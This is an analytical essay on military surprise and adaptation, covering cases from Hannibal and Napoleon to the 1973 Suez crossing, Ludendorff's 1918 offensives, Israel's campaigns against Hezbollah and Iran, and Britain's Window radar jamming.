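It took the Americans a series of defeats to learn to fight at night. Off Savo Island on 9 August 1942, Japanese cruisers sank four Allied cruisers in about half an hour. Off Tassafaronga on 30 November, eight Japanese destroyers torpedoed four American cruisers, sinking one, and lost only one destroyer. The Americans had radar but did not know how far Japanese torpedoes could run, and their gun flashes gave the Japanese something to aim at. At Vella Gulf on the night of 6 August 1943, six American destroyers tracked the enemy by radar and fired torpedoes first.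 They sank three of the four Japanese destroyers without loss.

The submarine torpedoes that Cancian describes had three defects, and each made the next harder to detect. Tests in June 1942 showed that the torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep. After correcting the depth, crews found that the magnetic exploder often went off early or not at all, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, ordered it switched off in June 1943. The torpedoes then relied on the contact exploder, whose firing pin tended to jam on a square hit. The navy found this fault by firing torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff, and submarines had a dependable version by October. The longest delay in the table was therefore the time taken to repair an American weapon.

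### Adaptation or production?

Dates help to separate the two explanations. The first of the new *Essex*-class carriers saw combat at the end of August 1943, and the Survey finds that US forces did not outnumber the Japanese air forces in the field until late that year. Yet the Americans had stopped the Japanese advance by the end of 1942, mostly with ships designed before the war, along with good intelligence, some new tactics and luck.

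American production made the later advance across the Pacific possible. During the war the United States commissioned 17 *Essex*-class carriers, nine light carriers and more than 100 small escort carriers. Cox counts only one new large Japanese fleet carrier that reached a battle. Japan planned 14 carriers of another class, but Whitman shows that it scheduled 12 for 1945 or later. Japan built 65,300 aircraft during the war, while the United States built about 300,000 between 1940 and 1945. Japan also ran short of trained pilots. By the surrender its pilots averaged just over 100 flying hours, compared with 600 for the Americans.

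If the Americans had learned nothing and had lost all three carriers at Midway without sinking any, they would still have commissioned seven *Essex*-class and nine light carriers by the end of 1943. Japan would have had six large carriers, with few replacements on the way. If the Americans had sent half their aircraft to the Pacific, they could have lost two for every Japanese aircraft built and still had some left. They actually lost about 27,000 aircraft there from all causes, while Japan lost about 50,000. Japan would probably still have been defeated, but later and with many more American deaths.

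This calculation assumes that the Americans would have kept fighting through two years of defeats, but Japan's leaders had bet that they would not. Learning may have mattered most because it produced victories in 1942, before the new ships arrived.

### What the surprise cost Japan

The way the war began also kept the Americans fighting. In August 1941 the House of Representatives had voted by a margin of one to extend conscripts' service. On 8 December, Congress declared war with one member voting against. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of Japan's naval general staff, had thought it unwise to guarantee American entry into the war, but Yamamoto got his way.

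The Naval Submarine League published an article arguing that Japan did not need to attack Pearl Harbor or the Philippines, because American politics made it unlikely that forces there would interfere with Japanese shipping. That probably overstates the case, and Record thinks war was likely by the end of 1941 anyway. But a war that started over British and Dutch colonies would have left more room for the compromise Japan wanted.

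The military gain was small by comparison. The Survey concludes that the loss of old battleships did not substantially reduce American fighting power against a Japanese fleet with more carriers and faster battleships. Nimitz thought it lucky that the fleet was in port, because it would have lost far more trained men in deep water.

Japan could hardly have surprised the Americans without enraging them, because the concealment that protected the raid on Pearl Harbor also caused the anger. Japanese diplomats were still negotiating in Washington as the carriers approached. A declaration of war a day earlier would have caused less anger but given Kimmel time to prepare. Paulson and Griffin's objection that the timing equation has no term for losses fits this case well.

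Luttwak, whom Record quotes, thought Japan's best option after Pearl Harbor was to sue for peace at once, offering to give up its ability to hold out for years in return for whatever the Americans would concede. An American president would have found such an offer very hard to accept after the attack.

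## The Egyptian crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973 and the Israeli recovery

Like Japan's leaders in 1941, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt hoped to make a quick gain against a stronger enemy and then negotiate, but he aimed for much less. Israel had taken the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the Six-Day War of June 1967, and the Egyptian and Israeli armies had faced each other across the Suez Canal ever since. In 1971 Sadat told his commanders that holding "even ten centimeters" of the far bank would transform his political position. On 6 October 1973, Egypt attacked across the canal while Syria attacked the Golan Heights.

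### What each side took from 1967

In 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed 304 Egyptian planes on the ground, and Israeli tanks crossed the Sinai in four days with little help from infantry. Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* describes how the victory shaped the Israeli army. More than half the defence budget went to the air force. The army converted infantry brigades into tank brigades and neglected its artillery, expecting aircraft to take its place.

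The Arab states defeated in 1967 changed more than Israel did. They built aircraft shelters and spare runways, so Israel could not repeat the success of its 1967 air attack, according to *Airpower in 20th Century*. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) reports that Egypt and Syria more than doubled their number of tanks, to almost 3,800, but put even more effort into anti-aircraft missiles and guns.

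Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft able to challenge Israel's, and that Syria would not attack alone. For years, Egypt's own generals thought much the same. In January 1972 the war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, argued that only a campaign to retake most of the Sinai was worth fighting, and that Egypt lacked the air power for it. Sadat dismissed him that October. An army advancing only a few kilometres could stay within range of anti-aircraft missiles on its own side of the canal. The Israeli belief became false when Sadat settled for this smaller aim, a change nobody could have detected by counting Egyptian aircraft.

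### An army hidden by routine

Egypt held large exercises by the canal every autumn. It announced the 1973 manoeuvres well in advance, and on 27 September Cairo Radio reported a call-up of reservists for them. Units marched to the canal to train and then marched away, leaving some of their men hidden behind a sand bank. On 4 October the government announced that it was demobilising 20,000 soldiers. On 1 October Egypt's field army commanders had learned the date of the attack, and platoon commanders learned of it six hours beforehand.

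Israel had responded to a similar build-up in May by calling up some reservists, at great cost, and no war followed. Military intelligence had correctly advised then that war was unlikely, so its advice carried more weight in the autumn. Israeli pilots had shot down 12 Syrian aircraft on 13 September, and INSS notes that the analysts attributed the Syrian build-up to fear of another attack.

Gawrych thinks Egyptian accounts give the deception too much credit and Israeli overconfidence too little. Israel had good warnings. King Hussein of Jordan travelled there in September to tell its leaders that war was coming, but military intelligence mostly doubted him, according to The Cairo Review (2023). Late on 4 October the Israelis learned that Soviet planes were on their way to Egypt and Syria to collect Soviet officials' families, who left the next day. Early on the 6th, a source close to Sadat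 convinced the Israelis that both countries would attack at 18:00 that day. The attack came at 14:05, a compromise between Egypt, which had wanted dusk, and Syria, which had wanted dawn. Israel had planned for 48 hours' notice of war and got less than ten hours.

### The crossing

Israeli engineers had built a sand rampart 20 to 25 metres high along their bank. To let tanks through, the Egyptians had to remove 1,500 cubic metres of sand for each gap. With explosives and a bulldozer, this took 60 men five or six hours when they were not under fire. In 1971 a young officer suggested washing the sand away with pumps. Tests showed that five pumps, two German and three British, could open a gap in two hours. Israeli planners had allowed at least 24 hours for the Egyptians to breach the rampart and establish themselves. They apparently missed the significance of the pumps, although the Egyptians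 used them in training.

The first 8,000 men crossed in rubber boats. Many carried Saggers, Soviet anti-tank missiles with a range of about a mile, which the operator steered through a trailing wire. Others had RPG-7 rocket launchers for closer targets. They went past the Israeli forts and waited for Israeli tanks. Anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian bank covered about 20 km of the Sinai, so the planned advance of 12 to 15 km would stay within their range.

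By dawn on 7 October, Egypt had moved about 50,000 men and 400 tanks across the canal, with 280 men killed. Its staff had predicted 17,000 casualties.

### Losses in the first days

Israel's tank crews drove straight at the canal, often to rescue the forts' garrisons. The division in the Sinai started with 291 tanks and had about 100 left by the end of the next morning. On 8 October a second division attacked with 183 tanks and ended the day with roughly 100. Two of its battalions, of about 25 tanks each, lost 18 within minutes of meeting the Egyptian defences.

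The Israeli air force lost 30 aircraft in the first 27 hours, on both fronts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) puts the total after three days at 50, in about 1,220 sorties. At that loss rate, about 4% per sortie, an aircraft has about an even chance of surviving 17 sorties.

The CIA's study gives the new missiles a smaller role than their fame from these losses suggests. It estimates that other tanks hit at least 75% of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war. That figure covers both fronts and all 19 days, so Saggers may have done much more of the damage in the Sinai at the start. The study also finds that Israel lost aircraft at a lower rate over the whole war than in 1967. The air defences mattered mainly because they disrupted Israeli attacks, as pilots released their bombs from further away and often missed.

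Gawrych attributes most of the heavy losses of the first two days to attempts to reach the forts, which a better-informed command would have evacuated. Murray (2014), in *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, similarly thinks the timing of the attack surprised the Israelis less than the way the Arab armies fought. Israeli experts have debated the causes of the early defeat for decades. According to *Strategic surprise or fundamental flaws?*, they at first blamed the lack of warning, and many later blamed poor preparation. Warning would have brought more tanks to the canal, but their crews would still have expected Egyptian infantry to run from them.

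### Recovery in the Sinai

Israeli crews quickly understood the Sagger missile because they could see it coming. Its operator had to keep steering until it hit, so he was vulnerable for the whole flight. Crews began assigning one tank in each formation to watch for launches and warn the others to take cover. They also fired at the launch point, which could distract the operator and send the missile astray. The best answer was the old tactic of sending infantry with the tanks to deal with the missile teams, backed by artillery, but the army had too little of either.

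David Elazar, the chief of staff, ordered a halt to attacks in the Sinai early on 9 October so that Israel could deal with Syria first. General Ariel Sharon attacked anyway and lost about 50 tanks. The blind charges mostly stopped then, three or four days after the first use of the Sagger.

On 14 October the Egyptians gave up their main advantage. Syria was losing and had begged for help, so Sadat ordered an advance towards the Sinai passes, over 50 km from the canal and well beyond the missile cover. His chief of staff and both field army commanders objected. The Egyptians drove across open ground with the sun in their eyes, towards Israeli tanks in prepared positions and some newly delivered American anti-tank missiles. They lost about 250 tanks, more than in the whole war until then. (The CIA's study says 200, and Israeli intelligence estimated 280.)

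This was a great Israeli victory but weak evidence that Israel had found a counter to the Sagger, since the Egyptians were now the ones attacking. A better test came the next night, when Sharon's division set out to cross the canal near the Great Bitter Lake and one of its brigades ran into dug-in Egyptian troops. The brigade lost 56 of its 97 tanks in 12 hours. Paratroopers had to help clear the road to the crossing and suffered heavy casualties. The division did get across, and Jennings (2023), in *Crossing under Fire*, cites it as an example of recovery from devastating losses. But Egyptian infantry in good positions could still wreck an Israeli tank brigade ten days into the war.

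The first Israeli tanks crossed the canal by raft on the morning of 16 October. Over the following days, ground troops overran missile sites on the Egyptian side, which opened a gap in the air defences. Israeli air activity peaked between 18 and 22 October. The air force had no good way to counter the missiles on its own, and lost five Phantom jets in a single raid near the end of the war. By the final ceasefire, the Israelis had surrounded Egypt's Third Army of 30,000 to 40,000 men.

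### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

After the war, Israel bought more self-propelled guns and armoured carriers, so infantry and artillery could keep up with the tanks. The air force took longer to solve the problem of Soviet-made missiles, which had already shot down Israeli aircraft along the canal in 1969 and 1970.

In 1981 Syria began moving missile batteries into the Bekaa Valley in Lebanon. Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, and on 9 June its air force attacked 19 batteries in the valley. Israeli crews had practised for months on dummy sites in the Negev desert. Drones tracked the batteries, several of which were mobile, and sent video to the command post in Tel Aviv. The attack began with more of these drones, which lured the Syrians into switching on their radars. Phantoms then fired missiles that homed in on the radar signals, while other aircraft jammed Syrian communications.

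Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Israelis destroyed all 19 batteries within two hours and lost no aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* puts the number destroyed at 15. Over the next two days, Israeli pilots also shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft. David Ivry, the Israeli air force commander, later said that losing none of his own aircraft was mainly luck.

The Israeli air force took eight years and eight months from October 1973 to develop a reliable counter to surface-to-air missiles. Syria then stopped trying to win that contest and started buying Scuds. Ivry recalled that Syria's defence minister had concluded that the next war would be fought with surface-to-surface missiles.

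Finkel (2011), in *On Flexibility*, uses Israel's recoveries from the Sagger anti-tank missile and from anti-aircraft missiles to argue that armies should prepare to recover quickly from surprise, because trying to predict the next battlefield generally fails. Israel Defense's *On Flexibility* also reports his point that trying to predict can make surprise more likely. The Sagger case supports him well, because crews improvised tactics within days without a forecast to guide them. The anti-aircraft case supports him less well, because the air force depended on the army to break the missile belt during the war, and the later solution took years of research and detailed intelligence about one enemy. Even flexible commanders also need enough territory to recover in. Israel could absorb the loss of two-thirds of a division's tanks in the Sinai, far from its own towns, but it had no such depth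 on the Golan.

### What Sadat gained

Egypt's political gain has far outlasted its military advantage, which it held for about eight days. Sadat had ordered the army to inflict the heaviest possible losses and did not mention destroying Israel's forces. More than 2,800 Israelis died, in a country of just over three million. Prime Minister Golda Meir resigned in April 1974. In March 1979 Egypt and Israel signed a treaty under which Israel returned the whole of the Sinai.

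An attacker who uses a gain to start negotiations before the victim has fully countered the attack can keep that gain after the surprise has worn off. Sadat had tried to interest Washington without a war, most dramatically by expelling his Soviet advisers in 1972, but had failed. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought a long stalemate suited the United States. He changed his approach after the crossing, and after Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States.

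But Sadat came close to losing everything he had won. He agreed to a ceasefire only on the night of 20 October, when he feared his army would collapse. By the time the fighting stopped, Israel had surrounded the Third Army, and it let food and medicine through only under American pressure. Israel's recovery gave it something to trade and gave Sadat a reason to settle. The treaty still took more than five years of American diplomacy and a great deal of American money.

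Syria attacked at the same hour and achieved the same surprise, but it tried to take the whole of the Golan at once. Israel drove Syrian forces back beyond their starting line, and Syria did not regain the heights. Sadat's limited aim and his diplomacy probably explain some of the difference in outcome, as does geography, since the Golan overlooks Israeli towns and the Sinai was much easier to give up. The crossing probably made a settlement possible, but Israel's recovery and American pressure did at least as much to decide its terms.

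### Surprised again in 2023

An official commission investigated the failure of warning in 1973 and recommended removing the head of military intelligence and three of his officers. Israeli intelligence studied the failure for decades. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters launched a surprise attack from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages.

Several features of the 1973 surprise recurred in 2023. Hamas had rehearsed a mass border crossing openly, even on television, and the analysts thought it was keeping its fighters in practice. In July 2023 one Israeli analyst warned that the exercises matched the attack plan Israel already had, and observers on the border kept reporting rehearsals. Officers dismissed these reports for the same reason they had dismissed the plan, according to Military Strategy Magazine. The army apparently had no plan for responding to a large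 surprise attack from Gaza. Yaakov Amidror, a former national security adviser, explained that an army "does not prepare itself for things it thinks are impossible".

Israel had kept the lessons of 1973 that it could build into equipment and training, such as sending infantry with tanks and hunting missile batteries with drones. Crews practise these methods, and exercises show whether they still work. Distrust of one's own assessments is harder to maintain, because each quiet year makes it look unnecessary and it has to be applied anew to each enemy. An officer could have known exactly how Egypt massed five divisions by the canal and still not have asked what a few thousand lightly armed men could do to a half-manned fence.

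Azar Gat counts the 1973 attack among successful opening surprises, but he thinks Israel was worse prepared in 2023. In 1973 commanders had at least asked what would happen if the intelligence assessment was wrong. They raised the number of tanks on the Golan from 77 to 177 in the days before the war, which he believes saved the heights. In 2023 signs of unusual activity in Gaza came in overnight, but the units on the border did not even go on the standard dawn alert.

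## Campaigns that strung several surprises together

Egypt and Hamas each surprised Israel once, fifty years apart. A few attackers have surprised the same opponent several times within a few years, or even a few days. These campaigns are the closest historical match for a chain of surprises.

### Hannibal in Italy

The Carthaginian general Hannibal invaded Italy in 218 BC and surprised Roman armies five times in just over 19 months, with a different trick each time. At the river Trebia that December, his cavalry provoked the Romans into wading through freezing water before breakfast, while 2,000 of his men hid in an overgrown stream bed. The Romans were wary of woods, where Gauls had ambushed them before, but not of open ground. About 20,000 of their 40,000 men died. Six months later Hannibal hid his whole army in the hills above Lake Trasimene and attacked a Roman column marching along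 the shore. His men killed 15,000 of the 25,000 Romans and captured most of the rest.

Rome then made Quintus Fabius Maximus dictator. Fabius followed Hannibal along the high ground, attacked his foraging parties and refused to give battle. Hannibal still surprised the Romans. That September, when Fabius blocked the way out of a valley in Campania, Hannibal's men tied burning torches to the horns of 2,000 oxen and drove them up a ridge at night. The Romans guarding the pass chased the lights, and Hannibal's army marched out. In the autumn he ambushed Fabius's impatient deputy, Minucius, but Fabius arrived in time to save most of the force. Rome lost about 6,000 men in these two surprises, compared with more than 40,000 at Trebia and Trasimene. Hannibal was as inventive as before, but his surprises did much less damage to an army that stayed in the hills.

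Many Romans thought this policy cowardly, because Hannibal burned farms while Fabius watched. After Fabius's term ended, Rome sent more than 80,000 men to fight Hannibal. They met him at Cannae on 2 August 216, on a plain with nowhere to hide an ambush. This time Hannibal used his battle line as the trap. Its centre gave way, the infantry on either side turned inwards, and his cavalry closed the rear. The historian Livy put the Roman dead at 48,200, and Polybius put them at 70,000.

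Capua and much of southern Italy went over to Hannibal. Rome returned to Fabius's policy, retook the rebel cities one by one, and fought Carthage in Spain and Sicily, where Hannibal was not in command. He could still surprise Romans, and in 208 his men ambushed and killed the consul Marcellus. But he stayed in Italy until 203 without another victory on the scale of Cannae. Scipio, who had invaded Africa by then, beat him at Zama in 202 with a cavalry charge into his rear much like the one at Cannae. The Romans had therefore found an effective counter in 217, but they stuck to it only after their defeat at Cannae.

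### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. In November he entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, as a guest and took the emperor Moctezuma prisoner. Francisco Pizarro, who knew the story, seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in Peru in November 1532. He had 168 men, and tens of thousands of Inca soldiers were camped nearby. The tactic worked again after 13 years because Pizarro used it on a different ruler, who had apparently never heard of Moctezuma's capture.

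The fighting after the surprise wore off is a better guide to how much it contributed. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed perhaps half his men. When he came back the next year, they had planted stakes in the lake to stop his boats and fixed captured swords to long poles to fight his horses. He took the city only after a siege of nearly three months, with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other peoples hostile to the Aztecs. By then smallpox had killed Moctezuma's successor and a large part of the population.

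The Incas were just finishing a civil war when Pizarro arrived. An epidemic, probably smallpox, may have started the war by killing the previous emperor. Atahualpa's enemies helped the Spaniards. In 1536 Manco Inca rebelled and besieged Cuzco for ten months. His men flooded fields to stop the horses and destroyed several relief columns by rolling boulders onto them in the mountain passes. Fewer than 200 Spaniards held the city, again with many local allies.

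The Aztec and Inca empires both found partial counters to Spanish horses and steel within about four years, but both still lost. Spain's local allies and disease probably decided the outcome, although disease killed those allies too. Neither factor was wholly separate from surprise. Seizing an emperor kept a handful of Spaniards alive long enough to recruit allies and made them look worth joining.

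### Napoleon and the plan to avoid him

From 1805 to 1809 Napoleon won a major campaign almost every year, against changing enemies. In September 1805 the Austrian general Karl Mack waited at Ulm on the Danube for a French attack from the west. Napoleon used cavalry to feign that attack while his main army marched round to the north and got behind Mack, who surrendered on 20 October. At Austerlitz on 2 December, Napoleon deliberately gave up some high ground and left his right wing weak. When the Austrians and Russians came down to attack that wing, he retook the heights and split their army. He lost about 9,000 men, and they lost at least 27,000, including prisoners. Prussia had watched the 1805 war without joining it, but Napoleon destroyed its army in much the same way in 1806.

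Austria learned more, and reorganised its army into corps, the self-contained formations that let Napoleon's columns march separately and fight together. In May 1809 it defeated him at Aspern, outside Vienna. He won at Wagram that July, but each side lost well over 30,000 men. When he beat the Russians and Prussians at Bautzen in May 1813, he probably lost more men than they did, and he had too few cavalry left to pursue them after his disaster in Russia the year before.

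During a truce that summer, the allied commanders met at Trachenberg in Silesia and agreed that any army Napoleon approached in person would retreat while the others attacked his marshals elsewhere. One of the planners, Crown Prince Charles John of Sweden, was a former French marshal.

Between 23 August and 6 September the allies beat four of Napoleon's subordinates in four battles. In the same fortnight their main army broke the rule against fighting Napoleon himself. It lost at least 38,000 men at Dresden, and he lost 10,000. Dresden's fortifications and heavy rain helped him, but the contrast with his subordinates' defeats suggests that his skill had declined very little. The allies next fought him in October at Leipzig, where they had about 360,000 men and he had fewer than 200,000.

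In February 1814, although his army in France was small, Napoleon beat parts of one allied army four times in five days. The main allied army drew back rather than fight him, and in late March the allies marched past him to Paris. He abdicated a week after the city fell.

### Ludendorff's five offensives

Germany's offensives of 1918 come closest to showing how surprise wears off within a single campaign, because the same commander used the same method five times in four months. Russia had left the war, and General Erich Ludendorff wanted to win in the west before the Americans arrived in strength. In the main attacks, his gunners skipped the usual ranging shots, which would have revealed the plan. They fired gas and explosive shells for a few hours, and then specially trained infantry went around strongpoints instead of storming them. The Germans had tried these tactics at Riga and Caporetto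 in 1917.

| Offensive | Days since the last one began | Deepest advance | German losses | Allied losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael, 21 March | – | 65 km | 240,000 | 255,000 |
| Georgette, 9 April | 19 | 15–20 km | 85,000 | 110,000 |
| Blücher, 27 May | 48 | 55 km | 100,000–130,000 | 127,000 |
| Gneisenau, 9 June | 13 | 14 km | 30,000 | 35,000 |
| Marneschutz-Reims, 15 July | 36 | 6 km | 168,000* | 133,000* |

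*Including the Allied counter-offensive that followed.

All these figures are approximate. The German loss for Georgette is the 325,000 that History on the Net gives for both offensives combined, minus the loss for Michael.

The third offensive went almost as deep as the first. It came after the longest pause between offensives and struck a French army that had not yet faced a full attack of this kind on its own front. *1918*, a Cambridge University Press account of the French army that year, describes what went wrong. Philippe Pétain, the French commander-in-chief, wanted his armies to hold the front line lightly and fight on a second position several kilometres back. General Denis Duchêne refused, because the French had lost many men in 1917 taking the ridge he now held. He packed the front line with men, and the Germans, who had 3.7 guns for every Allied gun, bombarded it. They had crossed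 the river Aisne by 11 a.m., before anyone had blown up the bridges.

Less than two weeks later, the French were ready for Gneisenau because aerial observers, deserters and a deciphered radio message had revealed it. General Georges Humbert kept fewer men in the front line and opened fire before the German bombardment was due. Roads to the Great War's *100 Years Ago* (2018) calls Gneisenau the first of the offensives without notable tactical gains. That is a little harsh, since Royal Irish's *Op GNEISENAU* credits the offensive with a nine-mile advance, but a French counter-attack stopped it within three days.

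Knowing the time and place of an attack was not enough without the right defence. In April the French had learned from prisoners that the Germans were about to attack Mount Kemmel in Flanders, but the Germans still took the hill in 70 minutes.

By July the French had both. Retherford and Willis's *The Decisive Impact of French Military Intelligence on the German Marneschutz-Reims Offensive* traces how the French pieced the German plan together. On 30 June they captured an officer who had swum the Marne against orders. On the evening of 14 July some newly captured Germans urgently asked for their gas masks back, and one admitted that the bombardment would start at midnight. French guns opened fire ten minutes before it was due. East of Reims, General Henri Gouraud had left little more than machine-gun posts in his outer line. The Spectator (1918) reported that week that the German storm troops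 had worn themselves out on these posts before reaching the main defences. The attack there stopped on the first morning. West of Reims, where the defences were only weeks old, the Germans advanced four miles beyond the Marne, according to History of War's *Champagne-Marne Offensive, 15-18 July 1918*.

The French took nearly four months from the first offensive, and seven weeks from their own defeat in May, to use Pétain's counter effectively. He had prescribed it before the offensives began, so the slow part was getting generals to apply it.

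German exhaustion is the rival explanation, as it was at Kursk. 1914-1918-online's *German Spring Offensives 1918* (2016) puts German casualties by July at nearly a million, though other counts are below 700,000. A million American soldiers had reached France by then. Gneisenau was also much smaller than Blücher, with 13 divisions instead of 29. But the size of the attacks can't easily explain why the July offensive gained the least ground of all, since it used about 50 divisions, though weaker ones.

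The ratio of losses changed much less than the ground gained. In each of the first four offensives the two sides lost roughly similar numbers of men, a rate Germany could not sustain with the Americans arriving. Ludendorff also misused his successes. He set no final territorial objectives for Michael, although it came close to Amiens, a rail junction the British army depended on for supplies. He did aim Georgette at another such junction, Hazebrouck, but dispersed his attacks and failed to take it. He meant Blücher to draw French reserves away from Flanders, where he planned a decisive attack called Hagen. When Blücher succeeded beyond his hopes, he kept reinforcing it and never launched Hagen.

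### Israel against Hezbollah and Iran

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and Syria. They belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and militia allied with Iran. Israel had hidden explosives in the pagers before Hezbollah bought them. Hundreds of the group's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 42 people, at least 12 of them civilians, and injured more than 3,500. On 20 September an Israeli air strike killed commanders of Hezbollah's elite Radwan Force at a meeting in Beirut, and on 27 September another killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah.

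Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it believed Israel was tracking its phones, and that precaution exposed it to the explosives Israel had hidden in them. News reports at the time said that Israel had wanted to save the pagers for a full-scale war but feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives. If so, Israel's decision to detonate them early fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which a sudden fall in a resource's persistence favors using it.

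Four surprises in 11 days left Hezbollah little time to adapt. It still fought the Israeli troops who invaded on 1 October, and a ceasefire took effect on 27 November. War returned in March 2026. Israel began heavy air strikes on 2 March and occupied dozens of places in southern Lebanon before a new ceasefire on 17 April, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu (*İsrail ordusu ateşkese rağmen Lübnan'ın güneyine saldırılarını sürdürdü*). Ben Kimon (2026), in *Hezbollah regroups as Israel holds fire under Lebanon ceasefire*, found the group reorganising and gathering intelligence in June. Israel was still striking southern Lebanon on 30 November, according to Arab News (*Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut*, 2026). Two years after the pager attack, Israel had kept much of its advantage but had not destroyed Hezbollah.

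Israel opened its 12-day war with Iran on 13 June 2025 in a similar way. Its agents had smuggled drones into Iran and used them against air defences and missile launchers, while other strikes killed several of the country's top commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran was expecting another round of nuclear talks with the United States two days later. It replaced the dead commanders quickly and fired missiles at Israel that night.

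On 28 February 2026 Israel attacked Iran again, this time jointly with the United States. The campaign killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This second attempt to kill Iran's leadership reached higher than the first, even though the government had seen the method eight months earlier. But the regime survived and hit back, as The Week's *Strategic success or failure?* (2026) notes, and the neighbouring Gulf states suffered badly. Al-Monitor's *Trump, Iran's president sign deal to end Mideast war* (2026) describes the June agreement, under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium in return for large-scale economic relief. Iran called it "a declaration of America's defeat".

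The two sides exchanged strikes again later that month, then agreed to stop, according to *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes* (D'Urso, 2026). Around 1 November, American media reported that President Donald Trump was considering new strikes (Semblen's *US weighs renewed strikes on Iran; Khamenei warns of response* collects the coverage). It is too early to say whether or how this run has ended.

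### How the runs ended

| Attacker | Surprises and timing | Variety | Main gain | What ended or checked the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannibal | 5 in 19 months | A new trick each time | Much of southern Italy | Rome avoided battle and outlasted him |
| Cortés | About 3 in 2 years | Hostage-taking, then new weapons | The Aztec capital | He won, with allies and smallpox |
| Pizarro | 1 large one | – | The Inca emperor and capital | The Incas learned but still lost |
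| Napoleon | About 1 a year, 1805–09 | Similar principles, new enemies | Control of much of Europe | Enemies copied, avoided and outnumbered him |
| Ludendorff | 5 attempts in 4 months | One method, new places | Up to 65 km | The French learned, and Germany ran short of men |
| Israel, against Hezbollah | 4 in 11 days | Two kinds of device, then air strikes | A crippled leadership | Ceasefire; Hezbollah survived |
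| Israel, against Iran | 2 in 8 months | Similar openings | Dead commanders, then a dead supreme leader | Iran held out for a deal |

Learning the attacker's method did most to end the run of surprises in 1918, when the attacker kept repeating it. The Romans never learned to foresee Hannibal's next trick, and the allies of 1813 never learned to beat Napoleon on equal terms, but both found that they could refuse battle instead. Refusing battle protects an army even from new tricks, because the attacker has no large force within reach to use them on.

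Avoidance is not always possible, though. Rome had enough men to fight elsewhere while Fabius's successors shadowed Hannibal, and the allies of 1813 had room to retreat. The people of Tenochtitlan, by contrast, lived on an island, and Hezbollah's leaders could not move out of range of Israeli aircraft. Avoidance is also hard to sustain politically, as Fabius discovered.

Copying took much longer. Austria needed about three and a half years after Austerlitz to beat Napoleon with an army organised like his, and Rome needed 14 years after Cannae to beat Hannibal at Zama. Most victims also had to survive heavy losses before any counter could help them. Only Cortés and Pizarro conquered their opponents outright, and they had the most help from causes other than surprise. The German successes of 1940–41 and the Japanese ones of 1941–42 ended against enemies with enough reserves to absorb the losses.

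### Surprises prepared in advance and surprises invented on the way

Israel's devices were an expendable source of surprise, one that is lost once revealed. Years of preparation let Israel strike on consecutive days, but nobody in Hezbollah would trust such a pager again. Hannibal and Napoleon had a renewable source, one that can still produce surprises after the victim knows about it. They used fast, experienced armies and their own judgement of each opponent, and invented most of their tricks as they went. They could keep surprising opponents for years, but their major surprises usually came months apart.

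Ludendorff's method could in principle produce surprise repeatedly, but each use required weeks of moving guns and shells. He hurried the Gneisenau attack, which was too weak as a result, and the five weeks he took over the July offensive gave the French time to discover it. None of these attackers managed both to strike as quickly as those who had prepared a stock of surprises in advance and to keep surprising the enemy for as long as those who continually invented new ones.

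### The bias in choosing famous campaigns

These campaigns are famous partly because the surprises kept working. Suppose 100 attackers achieve an opening surprise, and each later attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding by luck alone. About 12 of them would succeed three more times in a row, and historians would write mostly about those 12.

Hernando de Soto's failure is a useful corrective to lists of great surprises, few of which mention him. He was with Pizarro at Cajamarca and later led more than 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States. There he tried Pizarro's trick of taking a ruler hostage on one local chief after another, far more often than Pizarro did. In 1540 one of these hostages, a chief named Tascalusa, led him into an ambush at the town of Mabila. De Soto died two years later without conquering anything, and only about half of his men got home.

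A list of long runs is also biased in the other direction, because a run continues only while no surprise settles the war. The list therefore over-represents attackers who could not finish off their opponents, and it leaves out wars such as Israel's against Egypt in 1967, in which the attacker did not need a second surprise.

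## Deceptions and secret sources that were used more than once

The Second World War offers the best evidence on whether a trick can work twice on the same victim, because historians can read both the deceivers' plans and the victims' assessments. Britain and Germany tried to mislead each other for nearly six years. Some of their methods lost much of their value within days, but others kept working on the same officers for years.

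### Window

Window was the British code name for strips of metallised paper that bombers dropped in bundles. A bundle returned a radar echo much like a bomber's, so German operators could not tell which echoes came from bombers. Britain could keep Window secret only until its first use, since anyone on the ground could then pick up the strips and copy them.

In April 1942, the British Chiefs of Staff decided to introduce Window, but they withdrew permission after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that German bombers could use it to blind the radar in British night fighters. Webster and Frankland's British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (1961), follows the argument through some 16 months of delay.

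Meanwhile the secret leaked. Window inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*, and in October 1942 air intelligence called it "certain" that the Germans understood the principle. They did, and were holding back their own version for fear that Britain would copy it. Between 1 April and 14 July 1943 Britain lost 858 bombers and Germany lost 27. Charles Portal, the chief of the air staff, estimated that Window might have saved 230 British bombers and 16 German ones.

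By Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning, Britain waited too long to use its radar-jamming strips, because the stakes were high on every night of heavy bombing and the secret was losing value anyway. The delay did give British engineers time to develop airborne radar that coped better with the strips, but by 1943 Germany had few bombers left to drop strips of its own.

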